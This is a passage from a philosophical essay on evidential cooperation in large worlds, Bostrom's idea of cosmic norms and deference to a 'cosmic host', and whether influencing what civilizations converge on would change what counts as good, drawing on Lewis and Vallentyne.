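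ECL removes an owner's temptation to spend her resources on simulations of herself. If she makes them, she has evidence that correlated owners elsewhere are doing the same, and their simulations are worthless to her. If she switches to the common good, she has evidence that they are switching too, and she values what they make. Even a dictator who owned everything within reach would have this reason to switch, which is why Forethought favours encouraging ECL. Forethought doesn't apply the argument to owners who alter their values to avoid contributing, but it should apply there as well, because correlated owners would be altering theirs.

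The strength of that reason depends on how many correlated agents share an owner's concern for the common good, compared with how many share her private goals. Suppose ten million agents correlate with her equally strongly and all value the common good, but only 1,000 are exact copies of her who want the same simulations. Switching then gets her 10,000 times as much of the common good as she would have got of her simulations, an outcome ten times better by her own values. If 100,000 of the agents were copies, she should make simulations. The paper reports that its authors disagree about how closely private values correlate with ways of making decisions, and therefore about how large the gain would be.

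With equal weights on the example's scale, a galaxy of the common good adds a million to the compromise utility function, one for each owner, while a galaxy of one person's simulations adds only 1,000. If an owner came to love her simulations twice as much, the function would change, but no galaxy would be used differently. Forethought concludes that what the common good is may matter more than how much people care about it. People might agree to leave vast areas of space as nature reserves, or to punish wrongdoers much too harshly. Anyone with influence over the aim might therefore do more by changing what people consider the common good than by making them less selfish, although one owner in a million couldn't change the aim by much.

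Some people's preferences would undermine the argument. People today seem to give roughly the same share of their money to good causes however much good each pound does. If that reflects what they really want, they won't spend more on the common good when each pound does more for it. Others might prefer a smaller pact. A nationalist who values benefits to her nation 100 times as much as the common good would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people on Earth.

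### How hard may a civilization push?

Bostrom doubts that we should treat such influence simply as something to use to our advantage. There may be cosmic norms, which members of the cosmic host follow much as countries follow the Geneva Conventions. A civilization that respected these norms might still have some resources to use as it pleased, but the wider cosmic order, rather than its own morality, would determine how hard it may push for its own goals.

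His list of possible rules for voting on the norms shows why a civilization would be a poor judge in its own case. Suppose there are a million other civilizations with ten trillion inhabitants each, while ours has ten billion. We would have about a millionth of the votes if each civilization got one, and about a billionth if each person did. We would probably have even less if votes were allocated by energy or computing power, and extra votes for older civilizations would reduce our share further. We might easily persuade ourselves that one vote per civilization was the fair rule because it would give us the largest share.

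Some of Bostrom's reasons for deferring to the host are ordinary reasons for being considerate. If you share a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open, you have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. A new immigrant has reason to obey a law that seems mildly harmful, even if nobody would notice them breaking it. Bostrom also argues that the host may know better than we do. If moral facts don't depend on anyone's wishes, one species with a troubled history is unlikely to be better at finding them than far more intelligent beings.

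Bostrom adds that it might be wrong to approach the host aiming to get as much as possible, whatever the result. That would count against B's makers, who got a larger share of the 120 units by building an AI with different preferences.

However, the case for deferring depends on how good the norms are. The law in the immigrant example does little harm, and a guest doesn't have to help a cruel host. We also don't know what the norms are, or whether there are any. And if they reflect what civilizations have pushed for, a rule that newcomers should always hold back would leave the norms to whoever came first or had the fewest scruples. Bostrom allows newcomers a legitimate say, but we can't yet tell how large it is.

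### Would we be changing what is good?

Alexander identified the shared aim with the moral law, and Cotton-Barratt suggested thinking of whatever minds converge on as roughly the good. Bostrom likewise allowed that cosmic norms, or idealized versions of them, might be part of what morality is. These ideas become puzzling if we can influence what minds converge on.

Suppose there are five civilizations with equal weights, and each values every extra galaxy as much as the last. Two want mathematics, two want gardens, and ours is undecided. The shared aim will favour whichever we come to want. If "good" means what the shared aim favours, whichever we choose will be good. We can't choose wrongly, but the definition doesn't help us choose either. A single civilization would rarely be decisive among a million, but many similar ones might face the same choice together.

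Philosophers have long discussed a more general version of this problem. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999) defines values, roughly, as the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This seems to imply that other things would have been valuable if we had been disposed differently. Lewis replies that the theory doesn't quite imply this, but admits it "comes too close for comfort".

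One reply is to fix the meaning of moral words by the responses people actually have. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, compares theories that do this with theories that don't. If an action is wrong whenever the agent's own society would disapprove of it, torture for fun is permissible in any society that approves of it. But if wrongness depends on how one fixed group responds in one fixed set of circumstances, torture for fun is wrong everywhere, whatever the local society thinks.

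"Good" could refer to whatever the actual shared aim favours, much as "water" refers to H₂O. We identify water as the clear stuff that fills rivers, but if another clear liquid had filled them, it wouldn't have been water. Likewise, if civilizations had wanted other things, they would have converged on something else, but that thing wouldn't have been good.

Vallentyne points out that this reply turns the theory into a form of objectivism. If people's responses serve only to pick out some feature of actions, such as failing to produce the most happiness, then wrongness is that feature and no longer depends on anyone's responses.

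The reply also doesn't solve the problem of the five civilizations, which neither philosopher discusses, because our choice helps determine which shared aim is the actual one. Whether we choose gardens or mathematics, we can then say truthfully that our choice would have been better even if we had chosen the other, so we can't use that claim to decide between them.

We could instead fix the meaning of "good" by what the speaker's society approves of when the claim is made, another version that Vallentyne considers. We could then ask whether a change in the shared aim would be an improvement by our present standards. Our successors might use the word differently and welcome a change that we would regret. But this version abandons the idea that caused the problem, that "good" means what all the participants converge on.

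It seems simpler to deny that the shared aim defines the good, and there are other reasons to do so. Oesterheld notes that a compromise would usually weight interests by power, which most people would consider unethical. A compromise also leaves out everyone who can't take part, such as animals, unless the participants care about them.

If the shared aim isn't the good, it can be better or worse, and someone might reasonably want to improve it. A woman who thinks civilizations neglect animals might want the aim to give animals more weight. If moral facts don't depend on what anyone wants, she should first ask whether she is more likely to be right than the other participants, who may have thought about it for much longer. If there are no such facts, her own considered values are her highest standard, and she has as much reason to want the shared aim to reflect them as to want her own civilization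 to reflect them. But under ECL, her decision to push for her values would also be evidence that people elsewhere were pushing for animals to count for less.
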